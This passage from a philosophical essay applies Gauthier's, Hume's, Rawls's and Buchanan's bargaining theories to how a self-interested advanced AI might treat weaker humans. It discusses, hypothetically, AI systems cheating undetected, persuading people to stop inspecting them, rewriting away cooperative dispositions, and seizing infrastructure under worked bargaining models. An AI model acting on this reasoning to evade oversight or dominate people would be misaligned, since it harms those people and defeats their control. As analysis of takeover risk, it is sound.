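Humans might be able to examine an AI in ways that they can't examine each other, by reading its internal states or giving copies of it thousands of staged chances to cheat. Good inspection raises p and lowers a. The ratio p/a is then a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often honest AIs pass the test than dishonest ones. A test that passed 95% of honest AIs and 5% of dishonest ones would give a ratio of 19, which is easily enough for the ordinary payoffs above but far too low for an AI that stands to gain a hundred times as much from cheating as from an honest deal.

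An inspector also needs to know whether the AI will still cooperate when it could gain by cheating. An accurate inspection today gives little assurance if the AI can rewrite itself next month or hand its work to a successor with different plans. Programs that could read each other's code might come close to Gauthier's original assumption of transparency, but people would still have to trust the tool that read the code for them.

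People who know that an AI could be fooling them may refuse to deal with it. If they can tell which AIs are dishonest and refuse only those, Gauthier's argument works. If they know only that they can't tell, the prudent policy is to refuse every AI. Then p and a are both 0, and an honest AI and a dishonest one each get n, so neither disposition has an advantage. But the AI loses c − n on every deal it might have had, so if it wants those deals, it has a reason to make itself easier to read and to help people build tools for reading it. This seems to be the most promising use of Gauthier's argument for an AI that still needs human cooperation.

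Partial suspicion achieves less. If people start accepting only half of the AIs that look honest to them, and a dishonest AI can look exactly as honest as an honest one, then p and a both fall by half. Their ratio stays at 1, so cheating still pays.

Refusing to deal with cheats also has to be feasible. Uzan-Milofsky thinks that Gauthier paid too little attention to how honest people would exclude them. If athletes have agreed to race without steroids and one suspects a single rival of cheating, he can't take steroids against that rival and run clean against everybody else. It is equally hard to stop one dishonest shipowner from using a lighthouse. She adds that if Gauthier replaces Hobbes's system of enforcement with a system of exclusion, he should account for the burdens of exclusion as well. Those burdens could be very great with an AI that already ran hospitals and power stations, since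 refusing to deal with it would mean doing without them.

Eroğlu (2026), in *On the Possibility of Ex-Ante Constrained Maximization*, holds that Gauthier's theory covers only exchanges in which both parties act at the same time. People dealing with AI would often have to go first, supplying computers, electricity and authority in return for good behaviour later. Eroğlu argues that going first can be rational for someone who expects the others to reciprocate, and that those who benefit then have reason to become constrained maximisers themselves. That may be true among people who will go on needing one another, but an AI that needed nothing more from people once they had done their part would lose nothing if they refused to deal with it again.

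### Whether it is rational to act on the disposition

Even if Gauthier has shown that it pays to acquire a cooperative disposition, it doesn't obviously follow that it is rational to act on it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes an armed robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill the man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though the wild things he does under its influence are irrational.

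In a sillier example from the same debate, an eccentric man offers a woman ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose her, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of her own hair whenever anyone shouts "Eureka!" She presses it and takes the money. Within the four hours, her roommate shouts the word. Acquiring the disposition was clearly worth it, but tearing out her hair now would bring her nothing.

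The example is slightly unfair to Gauthier. The eccentric pays her for pressing the button, whatever she does afterwards, while Gauthier's partners offer her a deal only if they expect her to keep it. In a closer case, the eccentric would scan her brain and pay only if he found that she would tear out her hair. Even then, once she had the money, she could do better by not tearing it out.

MacIntosh poses a dilemma about what a constraining disposition is. It might be a mechanism, such as a hypnotic compulsion or a deadman switch, that makes the agent cooperate whatever she then prefers. Her cooperation is then neither voluntary nor rational, even though it was rational for her to adopt the mechanism. Or it might be a new preference for cooperating, for its own sake, with others who share that preference. She then cooperates voluntarily and rationally, but she is no longer constraining herself,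 because she is doing what she most wants to do. MacIntosh favours the second reading and thinks it fits most of what Gauthier says.

One of at least two other replies is resolute choice, which McClennen (1988) develops in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*. A resolute agent makes a plan and carries it out even when a later deviation looks better considered on its own. Such an agent can do better overall than one who reconsiders at every step, because other people are willing to rely on her.

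Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, compares constrained maximisation with team reasoning, in which people ask "What should we do?" before each asks what to do alone. In his example, two footballers must each choose left or right for a pass, without speaking. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. Obviously both should choose right. But a player who asks only what he should do, given what he expects his teammate to do, can't reach that answer, because right is best for him only if his teammate chooses it too. Sugden also argues that rational players can be described as cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma without contradiction. He takes the payoffs to record what each person prefers when choosing alone, and argues that this leaves open what it is rational to choose in a game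 with someone else.

These replies may be enough to show that a person who keeps her word to her own disadvantage isn't making a mistake. They are less useful for predicting what an AI would do. The footballers both want a goal, so it is natural for them to think as a team, but an AI with quite different aims might never ask what it and humanity should do together. An AI might also be able to get rid of its cooperative disposition, whichever account of rationality is right. MacIntosh notes that the reasons for acquiring the disposition are also reasons for dropping it once it has induced others to cooperate. A person may find it hard to change her character between making an agreement and carrying it out, but a program might do so in a moment.

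On one of his two readings, a built-in mechanism would force the AI to cooperate, and the AI would have a motive to find a way round it. On the other, the AI would have come to value keeping its agreements, and it would have no such motive because it would now count a breach as a loss. So if an AI needed to convince people that it would keep its word, adopting a new final goal, as Bostrom suggests, would probably serve it better than installing such a mechanism. But the new goal need not include any concern for people who had nothing to offer.

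### Whether the victim matters

The other objection is that Gauthier reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason. Suppose a man robs a sleeping traveller and nobody ever finds out. On Gauthier's account, the robber has misjudged his own interests, because a disposition to rob people would exclude him from worthwhile bargains if others could detect it. The traveller's fear and loss matter only because they explain why a traveller would refuse to deal with robbers. Most people would say that the robber wronged the traveller, and that the robbery was wrong mainly because of the harm to the traveller.

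Gauthier's account would give an AI equally strong reasons to respect anything that was useful enough and good enough at spotting cheats, whether it was a person, a company or an unconscious program. If a program had more to offer than a child, the AI would have more reason to respect the program.

One reply is that Gauthier was addressing people who don't care about the traveller. Someone who does care already has a reason not to rob him, and Gauthier's theory doesn't remove it. An appeal to the traveller's suffering won't move a robber who doesn't care, and a reason based on the robber's own ends is better than none. This reply is fair, and anyone who holds that reasons depend on an agent's ends will find it hard to offer more.

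Gauthier also supposed that society would bring people up to feel guilty when they behaved as straightforward maximisers. Uzan-Milofsky quotes his reply to Glaucon that a man who would cheat if he had Gyges's ring was never truly just, since a just person's feelings are engaged by the justice of an act. She thinks he needs this reply. Without it, his agents keep their agreements for fear of exclusion, much as Hobbes's subjects keep theirs for fear of punishment. But Gauthier is relying on facts about how human beings grow up, and an AI might deal honestly with people for years without becoming fond of them.

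An agent that respects others only because they can detect cheating also has a reason to make them worse at detecting it. If an AI could gradually persuade people to stop inspecting it, or make them too dependent on its advice to judge it independently, it would raise *a* and reduce its own reason for restraint. An agent that cared about them would have no such motive. At best, then, Gauthier's argument gives an AI reason to keep its bargains and perhaps to offer fair terms, but not to care about the people it deals with.

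### Gauthier's 2013 revision

Gauthier himself became dissatisfied with the theory. Uzan-Milofsky writes that from 1993 Gauthier no longer defended *Morals by Agreement* point by point, though he still believed in a morality based on agreement. He also came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point and preferred the assurance game, in which each player would rather cooperate as long as the other does too, so the main problem is trust.

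In a 2013 article, Gauthier went further and replaced the constrained maximiser with the rational cooperator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rational cooperators aim at a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that nobody could get more without somebody else getting less. They reject mutual defection because it wastes gains both could have had. When several outcomes are Pareto-optimal, they divide each party's gain from cooperation by the largest gain that party could have made, then choose the outcome in which the smallest of these fractions is as large as possible. Gauthier meant this as a different view of what it is to act rationally, not as a new motive beyond self-interest.

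Because a rational cooperator never treats the best individual move as the standard, the new theory avoids the awkward step of inferring that an act against one's interest is rational from the usefulness of the disposition behind it. But it gives up much of what made the original argument interesting. In his 1986 book, Gauthier tried to persuade a straightforward maximiser by the maximiser's own standards, whereas a straightforward maximiser who reads the later article can decline to become a rational cooperator. Uzan-Milofsky, writing before the revision, had already complained that Gauthier's notion of full rationality assumed the impartiality he was supposed to derive from it, and the complaint seems even stronger against the later version.

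Pareto-optimality doesn't protect the weak either. If Bill ends up with both caps and Rose with none, the result is Pareto-optimal, because Rose can't get a cap unless Bill loses one. The rule about fractions is meant to exclude such outcomes, but it divides only the gains that cooperation creates. If Bill can take Rose's cap, he gains nothing more by cooperating. Gauthier's proviso would forbid Bill to bring to the bargain what he had gained by making Rose worse off. But Bill has no reason to accept the proviso if he gains nothing from bargaining with Rose.

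## Hume and the conditions under which justice applies

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that the rules of justice do not apply between two parties when one is completely in the other's power. He derives this, in the third section, *Of Justice*, from the claim that usefulness to the public is the only source of justice and of its merit. By "justice" he mostly means respect for property and the keeping of promises, which is narrower than what most people now mean by the word.

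### Changing one condition at a time

Hume tests his claim by changing one feature of human life and asking whether rules of property would still be useful. If nature gave everyone more food and comfort than they could want, nobody would call anything "mine", because people could easily pick more fruit if someone else ate theirs. People already treat air this way. Likewise, if everyone cared as much about other people's interests as about their own, neighbours would not need boundary stones between their fields. Hume thinks that close families already come near to this.

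He then considers the opposite extremes. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever will save them without asking who owns it, and in a famine the authorities open private granaries. An honest man who falls among ruffians has to seize any sword he can. In each case, Hume says, the rules of justice no longer do any good and therefore no longer bind. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. People favour themselves and their friends but can see the benefits of restraint, and nature gives little freely but yields a lot to hard work. The American philosopher John Rawls later called these conditions the "circumstances of justice".

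Advanced AI might change some of these conditions. Hume judges abundance relative to what people want, so an AI's goal would determine whether it lived in abundance. An AI that needed only a fixed amount of energy might lose interest in anything people owned, while one that wanted as many paperclips as possible would always find matter scarce. Hume also imagines people who could each survive and reproduce alone. He says such beings would be incapable of justice, because restraint towards others would serve no purpose for them. An AI that could power, repair and copy itself without human help would be in much the same position in its dealings with people.

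### The creatures who cannot resist

*Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, traces justice to selfishness, limited generosity and scarcity. It does not mention equality of power, but its account already depends on reciprocity. Each person leaves other people's possessions alone because this is in his interest, provided they leave his alone. Two men rowing a boat keep time in much the same way, without having promised to. Someone whose possessions were safe anyway would gain little from this arrangement.

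In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines a species living among us that is rational, but so much weaker than we are in body and mind that it cannot resist us. Even under the greatest provocation, its members could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain us in dealing with them. They could own nothing that we were obliged to leave them, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

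Hume does not point out how this case differs from the earlier ones. When everything is abundant, rules of property are useless to everybody, but here they are useless only to the stronger species and would be very useful to the weaker one. Hume can disregard this because he is asking what is useful to a society, and he has said that society requires "a degree of equality", which the creatures lack. Their weakness therefore leaves them without protection and also stops their need for it from counting. The stronger species also differs from Hume's "sensible knave", who benefits from the rules he breaks.

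Humans could be in the creatures' position. Hume describes the creatures as rational, so our own intelligence would not exempt us. According to Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, the political philosopher Brian Barry noticed that our species could be the weaker one if it met another with advanced technology. Barry thought that on Hume's view justice would then lapse even among humans. That seems too strong, because Hume says only that the creatures could have no property that excluded their "arbitrary lords". People living under a dominant AI would still need rules among themselves about who owned which house, even if the AI could take any house it liked.

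*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents an economic model similar to Hume's case. It adapts an earlier "jungle economy", in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one at no loss to itself. An AI enters this economy owning nothing, but stronger than each human. In the only equilibrium, it takes all the resources it has a use for, and humans keep any that are left. They keep them because nobody stronger wants them, which is also why Hume's creatures keep their possessions. The model rules out coalitions, so the AI only needs to be stronger than each person separately. Hobbes would have objected to this assumption, since he expected the weak to band together.

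Hume's own condition is harder to meet. He describes creatures "incapable of all resistance", so the passage does not cover an AI that people could still damage or seriously delay.

### What compassion would protect

Once justice no longer applies, Hume says, the only check on the stronger party is its compassion and kindness. Zagorac concludes that this protection would be better than nothing but not enough. In Hume's account, people feel concern for distant strangers but seldom act on it, and even friends and relatives cannot always rely on their concern. Doing a great deal for others is admirable, but a person can do little for strangers without being vicious. Hume also does not say which of the weaker party's interests deserve attention. Hume's "gentle usage" leaves the inequality as it was and does not require the strong to give up anything they want for themselves.

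Compassion can also be overbearing. Zagorac describes an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which travellers on an advanced spaceship find rational beings whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The travellers could take the beings to another planet where they would live just as well, but the beings refuse to go. The travellers move them anyway, for their own good. An AI that cared about people in this way might keep them alive and healthy without bargaining with them or asking what terms they thought fair. It would provide the first and fourth of the four levels of treatment, but not the second or third.

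An AI might have no compassion at all. According to Zagorac, Hume's "humanity" depends on sympathy, the process by which one being's feelings pass to another. Hume regarded humanity as a basic principle of human nature that he could not explain further, and he thought that very few people, if any, were untouched by others' happiness and misery. But he was describing human beings, and an AI could predict exactly how much a person would suffer without caring about it.

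If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, greater intelligence would not necessarily bring compassion. According to a 2015 article on Oxford University Press's blog, superintelligence might emerge from programs built to make paperclips, fight wars or empathise with lonely people. The last might well be compassionate, but its compassion would come from how people had built it, so this offers no reassurance about an AI whose aims leave people out.

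It is unclear in what sense an AI without such feelings would be "bound" by the laws of humanity. Human observers would still condemn its cruelty, but that would not move the AI unless it cared about their approval or about what they might do next, and in Hume's case they can do nothing.

### Resentment and imagined superiority

Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that by equality Hume means the ability to make one's resentment felt. The weak creatures can understand orders, hand over their goods and resent having to do so, but they may be unable to change anything. Baier adds that the stronger party's rules could still protect them, as adults' laws give rights to children who had no part in making those laws. On her most charitable reading, Hume means only that the creatures cannot depend on such protection. Similarly, a group of AIs might agree on rules that protected people,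 but people could not keep those rules in force.

On this reading, justice applies to the weak only if they can make the strong worse off for mistreating them, but they do not have to match the strong in power. Zagorac thinks that a group could come to meet this condition by finding a new way to make its resentment felt, and could then press for better rules. A group could presumably also stop meeting it, for instance by handing over to machines the work that had made its cooperation valuable.

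Baier believes that Hume added the condition about power because he was thinking about women. In the *Treatise* he had defended stricter rules of chastity for women than for men, because he thought fathers would not support children unless they were confident the children were theirs. This raised the question of whether women had any part in the conventions that set these rules, or whether men had agreed on them among themselves. In the *Enquiry*, just after the passage about the weak creatures, Hume says that men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery and denied them all property. He says that men acting together are strong enough to keep this up, but that women can usually "break the confederacy" through social skill and charm, and so share in the rights of society.

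Hume's remark is condescending and seems far too optimistic about women's position in his time, but it shows that he did not think resentment had to work through physical force. Women had some influence over men because men wanted their affection and company. People might have similar influence over a group of AIs if some of the AIs were attached to people and refused to go along with the rest. People would not have this influence if the AIs were all copies with the same indifference to them.

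Hume's other example is the European treatment of American Indians. He writes that Europeans' great superiority over them "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" as humans are with animals, and that Europeans then threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He takes European superiority for granted, but his wording implies that Europeans overestimated it. An AI might also overestimate its own strength.

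The example also weakens Hume's hope that the stronger party would treat the weaker gently. Europeans had ordinary human feelings, but by his own account these feelings stopped restraining them when justice did. They also had a motive to exaggerate the inequality, since it excused what they wanted to do. An AI with some compassion might reason itself out of that compassion in the same way.

Modern philosophers have described these exclusions as agreements among the strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Carole Pateman's account of an implicit contract among men to dominate women, and Charles Mills's account of a similar contract among white people to maintain white supremacy. A contractarian can call such contracts irrational because the people they exclude could benefit from cooperation and give benefits in return. Women and colonised peoples could always make this argument,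 but humans facing a group of AIs could make it only if they had something to contribute.

### Rawls and Hart on rough equality

Rawls adopted Hume's conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He supposes that many people share a territory, that resources are moderately scarce, and that people are similar enough in strength and intelligence that nobody can dominate the rest. Everyone is vulnerable to attack, and the others can unite to block anyone's plans.

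Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask in *Artificial Persons* whether these conditions would hold for AI systems that had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Even a system with roughly human abilities could make many copies of itself, last indefinitely and run on computing power and energy. They recall Aristotle's remark that gods don't need to live in a city. They point out that the circumstances of justice explain why self-interested agents would accept fair rules. Without those circumstances, an AI might be able to cooperate fairly but have no reason to.

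But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that any being with the two capacities would still have valid claims on others, and that changed circumstances affect only what those claims are. They are mainly concerned with what humans would owe to AIs, but if they are right, humans would also keep their claims against an AI that gained nothing by respecting those claims.

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asks what rules any society must have if its members want to survive. His answer starts from obvious facts about people, such as that they can easily injure each other. Some animals have shells that make them nearly immune to attack by their own kind. If humans became like that, Hart says, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would vanish.

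Hart calls another of these facts "approximate equality". Much like Hobbes, he means that no individual can dominate the others for more than a short time without help. He thinks this makes mutual restraint sensible, and also makes punishment workable, because people who support the law are normally stronger together than those who break it. If some people were vastly more powerful than others, attempts to punish them might fail and would be at least as dangerous as the crimes. The weak would then have to submit to the strong "on the best terms they could make" and live under their protection. Hart expects that scarcity would produce several rival strongmen. They might keep an uneasy peace because each risked defeat, and they might accept some rules for matters not worth fighting over.

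If several powerful AIs took the place of the strongmen, something like law might exist between the AIs, while people would have only protection. The AIs' fear of each other would give them reason to respect each other's territory, but not the people living there, except perhaps as another AI's property. The weak in Hart's account can at least hope to get terms, presumably because a strongman has some use for followers.

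### Three ways in which justice can lapse

Someone who says that justice lapses between very unequal parties may be making any of three claims:

| Claim | What would have to be true | Does it hold for humans facing an AI that they cannot hurt or help? |
|---|---|---|
| The strong have no duty of justice to the weak | Duties of justice exist only where they benefit both sides | Only if Hume's kind of theory is correct |
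| The strong have no self-interested reason to be just | Restraint does not serve their ends | Yes, if the AI's ends leave people out |
| No stable rules of justice are possible | Nothing would keep the strong to the rules | Only if the AI has no lasting motive to follow them |

Hume makes all three claims in his paragraph on the weak creatures: that we would be under no restraint of justice toward them, that using our power would bring us no inconvenience, and that the restraints of justice "would never have place". He links these claims because he thinks the obligation to be just comes from the usefulness of justice. Someone who rejects that theory can agree that using our power would bring us no inconvenience and still hold that justice would restrain us.

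Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, similarly distinguishes the conditions in which people need rules of justice, those in which such rules emerge, and those in which the standard of justice applies. When a philosopher says that people need justice, Estlund asks which people, because the powerful may do better without any rules if they can win the battles and put up with some disorder. Perhaps no rules will emerge unless they benefit everyone, including the powerful, but it does not follow that only such rules are just. Estlund adds that an arrangement's failure to benefit everyone has no bearing on whether justice requires it. He does not defend this claim, and a follower of Hume would deny it.

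Estlund also describes three ways in which people's behaviour might fit a standard of justice. They might follow rules for fear of punishment, follow a convention as long as most others do, or be motivated to act justly whatever others do. Punishment would not work on an AI that people could not hurt. A convention would not last if the AI gained nothing from people keeping their side of it. An internal motive could last, because it would not depend on anything people could do. So extreme inequality does not by itself make stable rules impossible, but it makes them depend on the stronger party's character.

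### The objection from animals and disability

Many philosophers think that theories of mutual advantage must be false because of whom they leave out. Barry argues in *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), a section of his book *Theories of Justice*, that no such theory can give people a direct duty not to make animals suffer. People can train some animals to behave, but this does not make the animals partners in an agreement to treat each other well. Martha Nussbaum, in an extract published online by the Don Dunstan Foundation (2018), criticises Rawls for assuming that the parties to the social contract are roughly equal in power and resources, which severely disabled people are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eva Kittay adds that a contract between independent adults will tend to underrate the needs of those who care for dependants.

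The argument is that a theory of justice is wrong if it implies that we owe nothing to a severely disabled person who can neither contribute nor threaten anyone, since we clearly do owe that person something. Hume could reply that we owe such people humane treatment but not justice. Rawls says much the same about animals. He thinks cruelty to them is wrong, but that our duties of compassion towards them fall outside his theory. Barry finds this reasonable. It is less convincing for disabled people, who seem to have a claim to their homes and medical care that does not depend on anyone's kindness.

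The encyclopedia also describes several attempts by contractarians to include those their theory excludes. Lawrence Becker proposes that everyone join an insurance scheme that would care for any member who became disabled. This appeals to people who might need the care themselves, but an AI knows that it will never become a frail human. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that disabled people can contribute by trusting those who look after them, because widespread trust makes agreements easier to enforce. An AI that could already get what it wanted would not need this contribution.

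Andrew Cohen's proposal for animals applies better to AI. Suppose Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts that his dog Rosko has moral standing. If she agrees, she acquires duties to Rosko, even though he has nothing to offer her. Similarly, an AI that cared about people might refuse to deal with another AI unless the other left people alone. People's safety would then depend on how much the first AI cared about them and how badly the second wanted the deal. According to the encyclopedia, contractors may choose to protect only certain animals, and only when they give up little by doing so.

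None of these replies seems to rescue mutual advantage as a complete account of justice. But the objection does not show that a self-interested agent would treat the weak any better. Barry himself separates the two questions. He thinks Hume's theory has "impressive explanatory power" if it is about when moral constraints will actually work. It accounts for what victorious armies have traditionally done to the defeated, the near-extermination of native peoples in North America and Australia, and the way humans have treated other animals.

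Hume's theory predicts human behaviour imperfectly. Many societies spend a great deal on people who can never repay them, and some people give up meat for the sake of animals they will never meet. Compassion and a sense of fairness presumably explain much of this. An AI that cared only about its own unrelated ends would have neither, so the theory should predict its behaviour better than ours.

Barry's title comes from a thought experiment about fairness in which representatives of every species meet aboard Noah's Ark to agree on how humans may treat animals. None of them knows which species it belongs to, so they would surely forbid much of what people now do to animals. An AI that did not know whether it was an AI or a human would likewise want protection for humans. But a real AI would know, and self-interest gives it no reason to ignore that knowledge.

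Hume's theory does not predict that the strong will be cruel. His powerful species takes only what it covets, so an AI that wanted nothing people had might leave them in peace. But Barry observes that most of the suffering modern societies inflict on animals is a by-product of the pursuit of profit or scientific publication, rather than gratuitous. An AI could harm people in the same way, without wanting to hurt them, because avoiding the harm would hinder its other goals and they could not retaliate.

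## What a weak party can bargain for

Many cases lie between the rough equality that Hobbes assumed and the helplessness of Hume's creatures. A weak party may be able to cause some trouble or do some useful work, and a strong party that cares only about its own ends may therefore prefer a bargain to a fight. But the weak party's terms are likely to get worse as it gets weaker, and they usually become very bad before the strong party stops wanting a bargain.

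### The disagreement point

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* illustrates bargaining with a game. Two people each write down how much of a pot of money they want. If their bids add up to no more than the pot, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. The disagreement point is what each party gets without a deal, which in this game is zero for both. In real bargains it is often unequal, and the party that would do better without a deal can hold out for more.

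The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for predicting how rational people would divide the gains. For each possible division, work out how much better off each party is than at the disagreement point, and multiply the two gains together. The Nash bargaining solution is the division with the largest product. Suppose an AI and humanity are sharing a total of V, and would get d_A and d_H without a deal. If each side's payoff is simply the amount it receives, the product is largest when the two gains are equal. Humanity's share is then

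½(V − d_A + d_H).

*Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens, 2020) uses this formula for the weaker party in a conflict. It implies that humans lose half a unit for every extra unit the AI could get without them.

### A worked example

Suppose people own power stations and computers worth R. An AI could seize them all and leave people with nothing, but it would lose f in doing so. People's willing cooperation would add g.

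Without a deal, the AI gets R − f and people get 0. With one, the two sides have R + g to share. The surplus from agreeing is the difference between these totals, (R + g) − (R − f), which equals f + g. Nash's rule gives each side half of it, so people get (f + g)/2. With R = 100, the results are:

| Cost of seizure (f) | Value added by cooperation (g) | AI's payoff without a deal | AI's payoff with a deal | People's payoff with a deal |
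|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| 10 | −4 | 90 | 93 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 100 | no deal | 0 |

People owned everything at the start, but even in the first row they keep only 30. The value of what they owned does not affect this figure, because R cancels out. If the power stations and computers were worth 1,000, people would still get 30.

In the second row, keeping people leaves the AI 4 worse off, but it makes a deal anyway because fighting would leave it 10 worse off. In the last row, the AI loses nothing by using force, and keeping people would leave it worse off, so it has no reason to make a deal. Whether people would in fact add anything of value to a superior AI is a separate question.

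The equal split is debatable, but under any rule a self-interested AI will refuse a deal that gives it less than R − f, so people can never get more than f + g. To improve their position, they have to become more useful or increase the AI's losses from seizure. If they could reliably destroy 30 of the 100 before losing the rest, for example, the AI's payoff without a deal would fall by 30, and Nash's rule would give people 15 more.

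### Gauthier's rule for concessions

Gauthier proposed a different rule, minimax relative concession. Each party starts by claiming the most it could get without making anyone else worse off than they would be with no deal. The claims add up to more than there is, so the parties have to make concessions. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up:

(claim − share received) / (claim − disagreement payoff).

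The parties then choose the outcome in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. In the first row of the table, the AI claims 120 and people claim 60. Each side could gain 60. Both give up half of that, so people get 30, the same as under Nash's rule.

The two rules can also disagree. Suppose people could use at most 40. Nash's rule still gives them 30, because this limit only removes outcomes that the rule didn't select. Under Gauthier's rule, people can now claim only 40, while the AI can claim a gain of 60. Each gives up 40% of its possible gain, which leaves people with 24 and the AI with 96. Gauthier's rule therefore favours a party that can always use more, such as an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, over people whose needs are limited. Gauthier switched to Nash's rule in 1993, then moved back towards his original one in 2013.

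### Buchanan's contract of slavery

The example starts from what force would produce. The economist James Buchanan thought agreements among self-interested people have to start there. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people on an island without law. Each divides his effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing from the other, until neither can do better by changing the mix. Buchanan calls the result the "natural distribution", a term he takes from Winston Bush. Both people are wasting effort on theft and defence, so both would gain if they agreed to do less of each. Buchanan treats this disarmament agreement as the beginning of law and derives it "without any presumption of equality".

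The two may not agree that each can keep what he produces. Buchanan describes a case in which B is bad at producing food and lives better by robbing A than by working. B will respect A's property only if A first gives him enough to make honest work the better option. An AI that could easily take what people had made would be in B's position, and people would have to give it some of what they had made to get it to leave the rest alone.

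Buchanan says that a much stronger party may be able to eliminate the other, but may prefer to let it produce goods and then seize them. The two might then agree on something like a contract of slavery, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than they need to survive. The strong gain because they can use less force, and the weak gain because they would have less without the contract. Buchanan admits that this is a "somewhat tortuous interpretation" of slavery. He includes it to make his theory fully general, not to defend slavery.

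The case is awkward for the view that mutual advantage guarantees decent treatment. Both parties prefer this contract to having none, yet it provides the first two of the four levels of treatment, survival and kept bargains, without fair terms or care.

In the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan says the terms of a contract depend on differences between people that exist "or that are thought to exist". Humans might therefore get better terms from an AI that overestimated their ability to resist, though it would want to renegotiate once it discovered its mistake.

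### The Lockean proviso

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects Buchanan's starting point. He also rejects starting from the economist John Harsanyi's threat point, where each side has carried out the threat that most improves its bargaining position, even at some cost to itself. His own starting point excludes any advantage a party has gained by making others worse off. He calls this condition the proviso and bases it on Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that someone who takes land must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

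The starting point matters a great deal. This example again uses the first row of the table, where there is 120 to share, and applies Nash's rule throughout. The threat point assumes that the AI could give up a further 10 to leave people 20 worse off than if they had nothing.

| Starting point | AI's payoff without a deal | People's payoff without a deal | AI's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
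| Threat point | 50 | −20 | 95 | 25 |
| What force would produce | 60 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Gauthier's proviso | 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 |

With f = 1 and g = 1, the proviso raises people's share from 1 to 100.5 and cuts the AI's from 100 to 0.5.

It is hard to see why a purely self-interested AI would accept this. Lehning quotes Gauthier's remark that fair procedures produce an impartial outcome "only from an impartial initial position". That explains why someone who wanted an impartial outcome would accept the proviso, but the AI has no such wish. Gauthier also thinks that people will not willingly keep an agreement forced on them, and that constrained maximisers will turn down unfair bargains. In the first row, their refusal would reduce the AI's payoff from 90 to 60, but the AI gets only 10 under the proviso, so it would still rather fight. With these values of R and g, it would accept the proviso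 only if it lost at least 90 in the seizure, so force would already have to be nearly useless to it.

People could try to commit in advance to refusing any deal that violated the proviso. But the AI could likewise commit to refusing any deal that respected it, and it would lose less than people would if both sides kept their commitments.

Gauthier has two arguments against using threats to set the starting point for bargaining. The first is that a rational party would not carry out a threat that hurt itself as well as its victim. This is odd, since he elsewhere supposes that agents can bind themselves to act against their immediate interest. The second is that carrying out threats leaves both sides worse off, so rational agents would agree to renounce them. That is a good reason for two parties who can threaten each other, but an AI with nothing to fear from people would give up an advantage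 and get nothing in return.

He also concedes that people with superior technology can often violate the proviso and still get others to go along with it. He thinks the weaker side should then accept this if the alternative is no cooperation at all. The proviso, like the rest of his theory, is meant for equally rational parties, and he counts better technology as a form of greater rationality because it helps people achieve their ends.

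Even an AI that accepted the proviso might take a great deal. Suppose two men, Big and Little, are stranded on an island with wild fruit worth 10. Big is faster and takes all of it. He then beats Little until Little grows him a garden worth another 5. The proviso forbids the beatings, because Big gets the garden only by making Little worse off. But it seems to allow him to take the fruit, since he would have had all of it if Little had never existed. By the same reasoning, an AI could not seize the power stations that people had built, but it could perhaps claim the sunlight and minerals that would have been there without them. This is a strange result for a principle derived from Locke's "enough, and as good". It seems to arise because Gauthier makes the comparison with what would have happened in the other party's absence.

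### Rawls's complaint about threat advantage

In a 1958 essay, Rawls objected to the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's use of bargaining theory to settle questions of fairness. The encyclopedia quotes his complaint that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness". In the example, people get 30 mainly because robbing them would take a lot of resources, which is not what anyone ordinarily means by a fair share.

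Rawls preferred to measure mutual benefit from an equal division. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls did not want to measure it from people's existing prospects in an unjust society, where luck has made property very unequal. Gains measured from that starting point would reflect bargaining power that came from earlier injustices. An AI could accept this account of fairness without seeing any reason to be fair.

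Contractarians like Gauthier can't simply adopt Rawls's starting point, because they want to derive morality from self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strong may dictate the result if the starting point has no limits, but limiting it for moral reasons assumes some of the morality that the agreement was supposed to produce.

They could avoid this if rationality required the parties to bargain as equals. Nash's rule includes an assumption of this kind, called symmetry, under which parties in interchangeable positions must gain equally. John Thrasher argues that symmetry is a substantive restriction on the result, which rationality does not imply. Johanna Thoma replies that contractarians can derive it without moral assumptions, provided they are clear about what they are asking.

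Self-interest might also lead the parties to a nearly equal split. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, a party with a larger share has more to lose if talks break down, so it has less reason to be tough, which pushes the parties towards 50–50. But the model can produce an unequal split if one side has more bargaining strength.

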